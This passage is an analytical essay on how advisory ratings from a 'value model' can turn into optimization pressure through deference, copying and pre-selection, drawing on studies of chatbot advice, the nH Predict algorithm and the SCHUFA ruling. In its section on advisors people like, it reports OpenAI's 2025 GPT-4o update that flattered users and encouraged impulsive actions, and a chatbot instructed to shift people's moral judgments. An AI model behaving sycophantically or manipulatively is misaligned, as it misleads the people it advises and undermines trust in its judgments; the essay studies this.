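Deference isn't always a mistake. If the value model rates budgets more accurately than the board does, a board that follows it will usually get better budgets. Deference becomes automation bias when the board checks the ratings less than it should, given how reliable they are.

No experiment has measured how boards respond to a model of idealized approval. The evidence comes from chatbots, medical software and other decision aids.

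### Experiments in which people followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed their health, careers or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

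People who described their problem as very severe were somewhat less likely to say they had followed the advice (62%, the lowest rate for any level of severity). But the stakes of the advice made no reliable difference. Luettgau and colleagues had language models judge how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggested action was, and people reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. The trial did not randomize severity or stakes, so other differences between the conversations may have affected these results.

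The 75.6% probably overstates how much the chatbot changed what people did. Someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to see one. A conversation could also contain several suggestions, and the figure includes people who acted on only one of them. And the trial could not show whether people would have followed bad advice, because only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

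Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people catch bad advice. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

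Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they reported an error. They let more wrong figures through than the others but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). Beck and colleagues knew the views on AI of only the 1,230 workers who had taken a survey a week earlier. Among these, workers with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make people more careful later.

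The workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. It isn't clear how much deference contributed to the missed errors, because nobody did the task without suggestions, and the workers might have made the same mistakes unaided. They didn't accept every suggestion. On one table, only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge.

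*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, and others worked without AI. Accurate advice improved performance. Faulty advice made people less accurate than those who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also raised people's confidence, even when its advice led them to wrong answers.

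Two small studies suggest that AI can sway people's views about what is good, which is the subject a value model advises on. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that gave reasons for its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Discussions with a control chatbot did not shift judgments. Both studies concern opinions about hypothetical cases, and the chatbot in the second was instructed to persuade, unlike a model that only rates drafts.

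### Experiments in which people held out

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a moral decision that could cost people money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. The study had 572 participants, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisors.

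People pledged £25.8 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the chatbot far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and said it had changed their minds slightly more.

The chatbot's advice in conversation was very different from its answer when asked directly. When Maier and colleagues asked it how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 queries, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an advisor. In conversation, it suggested an amount 64% of the time, and the average suggestion was £36.7. Human advisors who named an amount suggested £35.9 on average. The chatbot also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Maier and colleagues conclude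 that it came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their perspective, which suggests that people partly shaped the advice as well as being influenced by it.

This makes the unchanged donations weaker evidence against deference than they first appear. Suppose everyone who got a suggested amount from the chatbot had moved halfway from the £30.4 that people pledged without advice towards £36.7. The average pledge would have risen by only about £2, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. If people had instead deferred 75% of the time to the model's direct answer of £97, the average would have been about £80.

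A value model that is given the board's preferences before it rates the drafts might be just as accommodating. Its ratings would then change the board's decisions less, which means less optimization pressure, but they would also be less useful as a second opinion. A hospital that had tested the model only by asking for ratings directly would not know how the model advises people in conversation.

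Experts using medical software resisted its advice in a different way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated their estimates for the same images with an AI's predictions on the screen. The predictions came from a real AI, and about half contained substantial errors.

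Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert changed an estimate from one side of 25% to the other, in agreement with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The study's rate of automation bias is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted judgments, or 7%. Some of those 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since no group estimated the images twice without help.

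Although more of these reversals did harm than good, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% also understates how much the AI influenced the experts. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. It is reasonable to give an equally good and independent adviser half the weight, but the experts also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though not as far.

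Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

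In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer without help, the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, although this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets changed their answers more often when the AI was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public.

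Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but this may be partly because they took the test in 2025, when AI was more familiar than in 2022, when the public took it.

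### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted.

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | People who said they had followed personal advice | 75.6% |
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong suggestions that workers let through, by type of error | 18% to 69% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Wrong AI recommendations that people adopted, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18% |
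| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | The same | 8% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | All assisted judgments in which a correct view gave way to wrong advice | 7% |

The pathology figure is low partly because its total includes all the cases where this kind of error could not occur, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The 9.0% and 3.9% in the aircraft study have the same problem, since their totals include trials with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, the rates roughly doubled to the figures in the table. A hospital that wants to know how its board will treat a bad rating needs the rate for cases with wrong advice.

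Self-reports add to the gap. In the donation study, people said the chatbot had changed their minds more than human advisors had, but the amounts they pledged didn't differ reliably between the two. If Luettgau and colleagues could have observed what participants did, and what they would have done without the conversation, the chatbot's effect might have looked much smaller.

Expertise seems to reduce deference, within limits. Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias, even when the software works the same way in each, offering one recommendation to accept or reject. They attribute many such contradictions to differences between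 tasks and users that the studies describe poorly. They say nobody yet understands why overloaded users sometimes defer to the software and sometimes stop using it.

People also defer more when checking takes more effort. Beck's workers reported fewer errors when each report required extra work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Time pressure has a similar effect. When Rosbach's experts had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They abandoned correct judgments no more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

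A rating of how good a budget is may be especially hard to check. A worker can compare a figure with the table it came from, but there is no similar source for a budget's idealized approval, so the board has to weigh the budget's merits itself, which is the work it hoped to avoid. Its members may still catch an obvious fault, such as a total that doesn't add up, but they are less likely to notice that the model slightly undervalues the care of dying patients.

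Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but the evidence is weak. In the UK trial, people with severe problems were less likely to report following the advice, but people given high-stakes advice were not. Paying people to be right hasn't clearly helped either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and accuracy did not improve. The bonus was small, so this result is weak evidence of how a hospital board would act when a mistake could bankrupt the hospital.

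### How much selection deference passes on

A simple model connects these rates to optimization pressure. Suppose the board sees *n* drafts, adopts the top-rated one with probability *d*, and otherwise chooses as it would have without ratings. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses a similar model, in which people follow an algorithm's recommendations with some probability and otherwise keep to their usual policy.

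Let *P* be the distribution of budgets the board would adopt without ratings, and *B* the distribution if it always took the top-rated draft. The board's actual choices then follow the mixture (1 − *d*)*P* + *dB*. KL divergence is convex, which means that a mixture's divergence from *P* is never greater than the weighted average of its parts' divergences from *P*. The divergence of *P* from itself is zero, so

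KL(mixture from *P*) ≤ *d* × KL(*B* from *P*) ≤ *d* × [ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*].

With four drafts and *d* = 0.75, the limit is 0.75 × 0.64, or 0.48 nats. The exact figure is about 0.33 nats if no two drafts are the same. Ratings can make any kind of budget at most 3.25 times as likely as it was without them, compared with four times under full deference.

The value of 0.75 is based on the UK trial, but only as an illustration, since the share of people who say they followed some advice is not an estimate of *d*. The hospital can't work out *d* from its own records either. A board with *d* = 0.75 adopts the top-rated of four drafts 81% of the time, because it sometimes picks that draft even when it isn't deferring. But a board that never looked at the ratings might adopt it just as often if its own preferences matched them. To tell deference from agreement, the hospital would have to hide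 the ratings for some decisions and compare how often the board picks the top-rated draft with and without them.

Even strong deference adds little risk when there are few drafts. In the earlier example, one draft in 10,000 lacks a billing office, and the value model rates drafts with this flaw above all others. The table gives the chance that the board adopts such a draft.

| Drafts | Divergence at *d* = 0.75, at most | Flaw adopted, *d* = 0.1 | Flaw adopted, *d* = 0.75 | Flaw adopted, *d* = 1 |
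|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 nats | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 nats | 1.0% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6 nats | 10% | 75% | over 99.99% |

A board that always adopts the top-rated of four drafts is far safer than one that adopts the top-rated of a million drafts one time in ten.

Partial deference doesn't move the turning point either. If the average quality of the best-of-*n* draft is *q*ₙ and that of a random draft is *q*₁, a board that would otherwise choose at random gets an average quality of

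*q*₁ + *d*(*q*ₙ − *q*₁).

Changing *d* scales the gain or loss from selection but doesn't change the best number of drafts. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues in which quality peaks at 12 or 13 candidates, average quality for a board with *d* = 0.75 is 0.42 with four drafts and 0.07 with 1,000, compared with 0.50 and 0.03 under full deference. A more independent board would lose less by going past the peak.

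### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the drafts are independent and come from an unchanging source, which isn't true if staff revise each draft in response to the last rating.

It also assumes that, without ratings, the board's choice would be unrelated to how highly the value model rates each budget. Suppose instead that the board would never knowingly adopt a budget without a billing office. If deference leads it to adopt such a budget, a choice that had zero probability has become possible. The divergence is then infinite, and the limit of 0.48 nats no longer applies.

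A single value of *d* is the least realistic assumption. Beck's workers let through 18% of the simplest errors and 69% of the errors that depended on the reporting rules. If a board treated budgets the same way, it would adopt the flawed winner of a million drafts 18% of the time when the flaw was easy to see and 69% when it was subtle. Its average rate of deference, measured mostly on good budgets, could be a poor guide to either figure.

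People can also follow advice partly. The pathologists usually moved part of the way towards the AI's number instead of adopting or ignoring it. A board can do the same with the size of the nursing budget, but the model doesn't cover such compromises.

Finally, in the model, the board chooses "as before" whenever it doesn't defer, but long use of the ratings may change how it chooses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Short chatbot conversations have also produced lasting shifts in people's moral judgments. If board members gradually adopt the value model's preferences, its errors will affect even the decisions they make with the ratings switched off. The hospital would then underestimate the value model's influence if it compared rated with unrated decisions, because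 the value model would have shaped both.

### Who writes the drafts

People who defer to ratings choose the top-rated option in front of them, but deferring doesn't add a search for options that rate higher. If the finance staff write four draft budgets without looking at the ratings, a board that always follows the value model applies only as much optimization pressure as best-of-4. That may be a poor way to run a hospital, since the board has given up its own judgment. But it is still far from the kind of optimization that makes a value model dangerous, because nobody has looked for budgets that the model overrates.

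This changes when a machine writes the drafts and uses the same value model to choose which ones the board sees. Suppose the hospital's planning software generates a million budgets and presents the three with the highest ratings. If about 100 of the million have no billing office and the model rates those above the rest, all three finalists will lack one. Even if the board ignores the ratings and votes on the merits, it will adopt a budget with no billing office unless it rejects all three. Its *d* is then zero for the choice among the three, but the software has already done nearly all of the selecting.

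The board's independence now protects the hospital only if its members notice what is missing from every draft in front of them. They can't find the fault by comparing the drafts, since all three share it, and the ratings don't reveal it. People make errors of omission in this situation. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors because their participants always received a recommendation before they could correct an answer. If the board knows that the three budgets were selected from a million, it has at least chosen to rely on a search and can ask for a sample of the rejected drafts. If it believes it is comparing three ordinary drafts, its advisory use has become optimization, however independently its members vote.

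## Can ratings become a target across many deployments when no single user optimizes them?

A board that always adopts the top-rated of four draft budgets applies little optimization pressure, provided nobody used the ratings to write or pre-select the drafts. Many organizations could consult the same value model this way, each seeing only its own few drafts and none looking for budgets that the model overrates. Their separate choices can still add up to strong optimization for high ratings if they copy the budgets that others adopted.

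### A million separate choices

Suppose a million hospitals each have four independent drafts rated by the same value model and adopt the top-rated one. As before, one draft in 10,000 leaves out the billing office, and the model rates such drafts above all others. About 400 of the four million drafts are flawed, nearly all of them at different hospitals, so about 400 hospitals adopt a flawed draft. If the hospitals had picked at random, about 100 would have adopted one. The ratings therefore harm about 300 hospitals, but the risk to any one hospital is still 0.04%, the same as if it were the model's only user.

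Adding up the KL divergences is a misleading way to judge how extreme any decision was, because the total grows with the number of decisions the ratings influenced. Each choice has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats, and the divergences of independent choices add, so a million choices could total 640,000 nats. A single search through a million drafts reaches only 12.8 nats, but it concentrates its selection on one budget. The hospitals spread theirs over a million budgets, and no kind of budget becomes more than four times as likely at any hospital.

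A mild bias in a value model does more harm when the model is widely used. If the model slightly underrates care for dying patients, it biases every hospital's choices in the same direction. If the hospitals used many different advisors, some of these errors would cancel out.

### What copying adds

Now suppose that each year every board compares its budget with those of three other hospitals, picked at random, and copies the one with the highest rating. After the first comparison, each winning budget is effectively the best of 16 drafts, although no board has looked at more than four at once. The number quadruples with every round, so after five rounds, counting the original choice, each winning budget is effectively the best of 1,024 drafts.

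| Round | Drafts behind each winner | Divergence, at most | Hospitals with the flaw, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 nats | 400 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.8 nats | 1,600 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.2 nats | 6,400 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.5 nats | 25,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.9 nats | 97,000 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.1 nats | 999,000 |

In the example from Khalaf and colleagues where average quality peaks at 12 or 13 candidates, the hospitals would be just past the peak after the second round. By the fifth, their budgets would be far worse on average than drafts picked at random.

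The calculation assumes that the budgets in each comparison come from separate pools of drafts. This is nearly true when a million hospitals pick their comparisons at random, but not when a few neighbors keep copying one another. Sixteen hospitals with four drafts each have only 64 drafts in total, so copying alone can't select harder than best-of-64. But if staff also make small changes to the budgets they copy, the process becomes an evolutionary search that can go beyond the original drafts.

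Slower copying delays the flaw's spread. If only one hospital in ten makes the comparison each year, the number with the flaw grows by about 30% a year at first instead of quadrupling. The flaw then takes about 22 years to reach 10% of hospitals, compared with four years if every hospital copies.

Hospitals can also stop the spread by noticing the flaw. With full copying, the flaw dies out if more than three-quarters of the hospitals that have it switch to a sound budget before the next comparison. With the slower copying, 24% is enough. Copying therefore favors flaws that are hard to see. A hospital without a billing office would discover its mistake within weeks, but a budget that gives slightly too little to dying patients might do harm for years before anyone traced the cause.

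How hospitals choose what to copy matters as much as how often they copy. If boards copied the hospitals whose patients did best, they would be selecting for patient outcomes, which would not especially favor the value model's errors. Copying turns separate pieces of advice into strong selection for high ratings only when people choose what to copy by its rating, or by something that closely follows the rating, such as a funder's approval.

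No study has followed a group of organizations that share a value model. The best-documented cases of scores becoming targets involve forecasts and user feedback, and they work in somewhat different ways.

### A forecast becomes a staff target

nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It is not a value model, because it forecasts the length of a stay from past cases and doesn't judge how good a stay of that length would be. naviHealth, a company that manages such care for insurers, uses it to compare each patient with a database of six million others and to set a likely discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020.

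Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing how the forecast became a target. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to the patients' combined days, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101 days at most. Former case managers said they risked discipline if they missed the target. One said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for missing paperwork deadlines.

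UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or giving staff incentives to do so. It told the reporters that medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. Case managers didn't have the final say, but they decided whether to ask a medical director for more days.

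A target this narrow puts pressure on staff even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose patients need 17 days on average, as predicted, with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager who let each of 500 patients stay exactly as long as necessary would, by chance, miss the 3% target about 8% of the time and the 1% target about 32% of the time. To be safe, staff would have to shorten some stays.

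One difficult case could use up much of the allowance. Ross and Herman describe a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16. Under the 1% target, a case manager would need about 1,600 predicted days, or 94 patients with 17-day forecasts, to absorb that overrun, unless other patients left early.

The target also made the forecasts harder to check. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted date and the patient goes home, the prediction looks accurate in the records, whether or not the patient was ready to leave. Later forecasts based on those records would repeat the error. Ross and Herman found no published study of how well nH Predict performs in practice.

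In this case, managers selected for agreement with the algorithm's forecast by setting the target and judging staff on it. Patients whose needs the algorithm underestimated were the most likely to lose care, although nobody searched for them. Some former employees thought the algorithm was useful and blamed how the company applied it. They said it was a guide before the takeover, but afterward they had to meet the date it predicted.

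That account may overstate how much the takeover mattered. In June 2019, almost a year before it, another insurer stopped paying for an 85-year-old woman's care on her 17th day in a nursing home, after the algorithm had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. She could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Evidently, an organization can follow a forecast to the day even without the 2023 target.

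It is less clear whether care got worse overall. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, that its denial rate for nursing facilities had more than doubled in the two years after the takeover. They also cited a federal finding, based on data from June 2024, that the company reversed 99.7% of the admission denials that patients appealed. Both figures concern admission, not length of stay. The takeover also brought new managers and standardized training, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

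Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to nearly 100%.

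The courts have not settled the matter either. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that the surviving claims depend on whether UHC kept its promise that clinicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UHC to hand over performance reviews and pay data for case managers and medical directors, which could show how much the target mattered. When the plaintiffs filed their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) in August, the expert reports and the motions to certify a class were still to come.

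A regional health authority could create a similar target with a value model by telling finance directors that their hospitals' budgets should have an average rating of at least 85. It would not have to run a search or change the model. A director whose budget was rated 83 would have a reason to revise it until the rating rose, and the authority might still describe the ratings as guidance.

### When a court treats a score as the decision

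In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered when a score becomes more than information. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA told OQ her score but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

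EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that calculating SCHUFA's score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's argument had implied that the score was not a decision, so the right did not apply. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

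The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection. Applicants could not then demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorizes it and includes safeguards.

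The ruling doesn't establish how lenders behave in general. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU settled this by relying on the German court's description. The CJEU also didn't ask whether lending had become better or worse. Lenders were selecting applicants by predicted repayment, which, like the length of a nursing-home stay, is not a judgment of what is good.

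A score can also decide a case without applying much optimization pressure. Suppose a bank refuses everyone in the bottom tenth of scores and ignores the scores of everyone else. The score determines the outcome for those it refuses, but each remaining kind of applicant becomes only 1.11 times as common among those the bank considers. That is a divergence of 0.11 nats, much less than for picking the best of four. The CJEU's test would probably treat such a score as a decision, which is right for the people it excludes, but that would not mean the bank is close to a turning point.

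The larger problem may come from many lenders using the same score. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, all three refuse only one reliable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same score and cutoff, all three refuse one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so no bank would find the problem by checking its own records. Hospitals that share a value model could likewise all reject the same good plan, and then none would have results showing that it works.

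### What rated parties learn

People whose money depends on a score try to work out what raises it. Nursing-home providers had adapted to a payment rule before nH Predict existed, and the algorithm was partly a response to them. Ross and Herman report that facilities made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, said on a podcast that many patients with private Medicare plans had spent 20 days in a nursing home because Medicare's rules allowed it. He had a business interest in saying so, but many experts agreed that patients were often better off at home.

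Providers then began to infer the new rules. The case management director of a Texas hospital told regulators that naviHealth would not approve nursing-home care for a patient who could walk at least 50 feet, even one who lived alone or had poor balance. She was complaining about the rule, and nothing suggests that her hospital tried to exploit it. But a hospital that believed this rule existed would have a reason to measure a patient's walking on a day when the patient was walking poorly.

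Rated parties can collectively learn which features raise a value model's ratings, even if each asks for only one rating. Suppose a long contingency plan adds one point to a budget's rating, while ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of five points. A hospital with two unrelated drafts has almost no chance of noticing this effect. A consultant who has seen 400 rated budgets, half of them with long plans, can compare the averages with a standard error of half a point, so the effect is two standard errors. With 1,600 budgets, it is four standard errors. The consultant may not know whether ratings rise because of the plan or because of the careful work that tends to go with it, but can find out by advising a few clients to add a long plan.

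Once the advice spreads, a long plan no longer helps identify a good budget. Suppose half of all budgets are good, and 60% of good budgets and 20% of bad ones originally have a long plan. A budget with a long plan then has a 75% chance of being good. If consultants raise both shares to 95%, that chance falls to 50%. The average rating rises by about half a point, although no budget has improved. The hospitals may believe they are following good practice. Budgets do improve, however, if hospitals respond to the ratings by costing each ward properly.

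Secrecy slows this learning. SCHUFA's refusal to explain its weighting made its score harder to game, but it also made the score harder for OQ to challenge. The CJEU's ruling gives people in her position a right to meaningful information about the logic of the score, and that information would also help anyone trying to improve a score without becoming a better borrower. A hospital whose budget gets a poor rating would want the same kind of explanation.

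### Keeping the advisors people like

Boards may also select among the value models themselves. If they can choose between several, they may keep the one whose ratings they like best, and developers may produce more models like it. The closest evidence comes from *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

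OpenAI chose to train on the ratings, so that part of the episode was optimized use from the start. But the users who supplied them were only reacting to single answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can like an answer today and regret acting on it next month. A thumbs-up records only the initial approval, which may be quite different from idealized approval.

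OpenAI made a second round of selection when it decided whether to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. Choosing between an old and a new version is only best-of-2, with a divergence of at most 0.19 nats. But approval ratings had already shaped the new version, so judging it by approval again provided little independent evidence.

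Combining changes made the problem harder to see. OpenAI often tests changes separately before putting them into one update, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. Suppose four changes each make one more answer in 100 sycophantic, and a test can detect only an increase of three or more. Each change would pass, but the model with all four would give four more sycophantic answers in every 100. OpenAI has not published figures like these, but its early assessment was that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic.

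OpenAI itself judged that the update had made the model worse. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It did not quantify the harm. At the time, OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users and one default personality for all of them, so its choice of version affected far more people than an ordinary deployment decision would. Because it controlled the version centrally, the company could also reverse the choice in about a day.

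Other research suggests that users would favor agreeable advisors even without such a training reward. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who found their advisor more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbots and human advisors. This doesn't show that agreement caused the better opinion, but a developer who selected advisors by how honest they seemed to users might end up with flatterers.

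Sycophantic advice may have effects beyond the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others. According to the *Science* paper's title, such advice also "promotes dependence", which would help a sycophantic advisor keep its users. Maier and colleagues criticize the paper's finding that chatbots are more sycophantic than people, because most of the human comparison data came from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. In their own experiment, which avoided this problem, the chatbot was still more sycophantic than people, but its advice did not measurably change donations.

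Akbulut and colleagues also cite a study in which users preferred models trained on user preference data over models without personalization. In their own experiment, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. If the same is true of value models, a board's opinion of its model after a year may partly reflect familiarity, and a renewed contract would be weak evidence that the ratings are good.

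A small difference in renewal rates could eventually change which value model most hospital boards use. Suppose 10% of boards start with a model that flatters them by rating their favorite drafts highly, and the rest use a more accurate one. Each year, 90% of boards using the flattering model renew, compared with 80% of those using the accurate one. Boards that don't renew choose between the two models in proportion to how many boards renewed each. The flattering model would reach half of all boards in about 19 years, or in five to six years if only 60% renewed the accurate model. No board would have asked for flattery, and no single company would be in OpenAI's position of being able to reverse the change.

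## Does every consequential use of a value model eventually exert optimization pressure?

Revising drafts, training on ratings, deferring to them and copying highly rated budgets can each turn advice into optimization. It is tempting to conclude that the same thing happens, sooner or later, to any advice that people act on. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Advice that changes decisions exerts some optimization pressure.
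- The pressure grows as people go on using the advice.
- The pressure grows past the turning point, after which more selection makes the results worse.

Advice that has any effect exerts some optimization pressure almost by definition, since optimization pressure is how far the ratings shift what gets done. But that shift doesn't have to be towards options with high ratings. For example, a low rating for a budget might lead a hospital board to question the finance staff, hear a good answer and adopt the budget, which it would otherwise have ignored.

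Only the claim about the turning point describes collapse. Drifting into training or search without anyone deciding to also counts as collapse, and is one way for the pressure to grow. A little pressure leads to collapse only if four more things are true: something carries over from one use of the ratings to the next, what carries over favors high ratings, the pressure can grow enough to reach a turning point, and nobody corrects the errors first.

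### What has to carry over

A hospital that picks the top-rated of four new budget drafts every year applies at most 0.64 nats of selection to each budget, however many years it continues. But selection accumulates if the finance staff follow the ordinary habit of entering last year's winner alongside three new drafts, provided the old budget still suits the hospital. The winner is then the best of four drafts in the first year, seven in the second and 13 in the fourth. In the example from Khalaf and colleagues, average quality peaks at 12 or 13 drafts, so the hospital passes the peak in its fifth year. By the twentieth year, the winner is the best of 61 drafts, although the board has never compared more than four at once.

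Whatever carries over from one year to the next must also favor high ratings, and it might not if the staff kept last year's budget only when patients had done well under it.

Optimization pressure can stop growing before it reaches a turning point. If the hospital drops the old budget every three years and starts again with four new drafts, the winner is the best of at most ten drafts. If its software can write only eight different budgets, all equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, however long the selection goes on. Some value models have no turning point because true quality never falls as the rating rises.

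The errors must also last long enough to do damage. As with copying between hospitals, subtle errors are more likely to last than ones a board would soon notice.

The word "eventually" makes the general claim easier to defend but less informative. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a supplier secretly starts training on the ratings. The chance that this has happened is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century, and it keeps rising toward 100%. The hospital could still have decades of safe use. By the same reasoning, someone will eventually discover the training if there is a steady chance of discovery each year.

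### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Advice can also feed back into the model that gives it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank forecasts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

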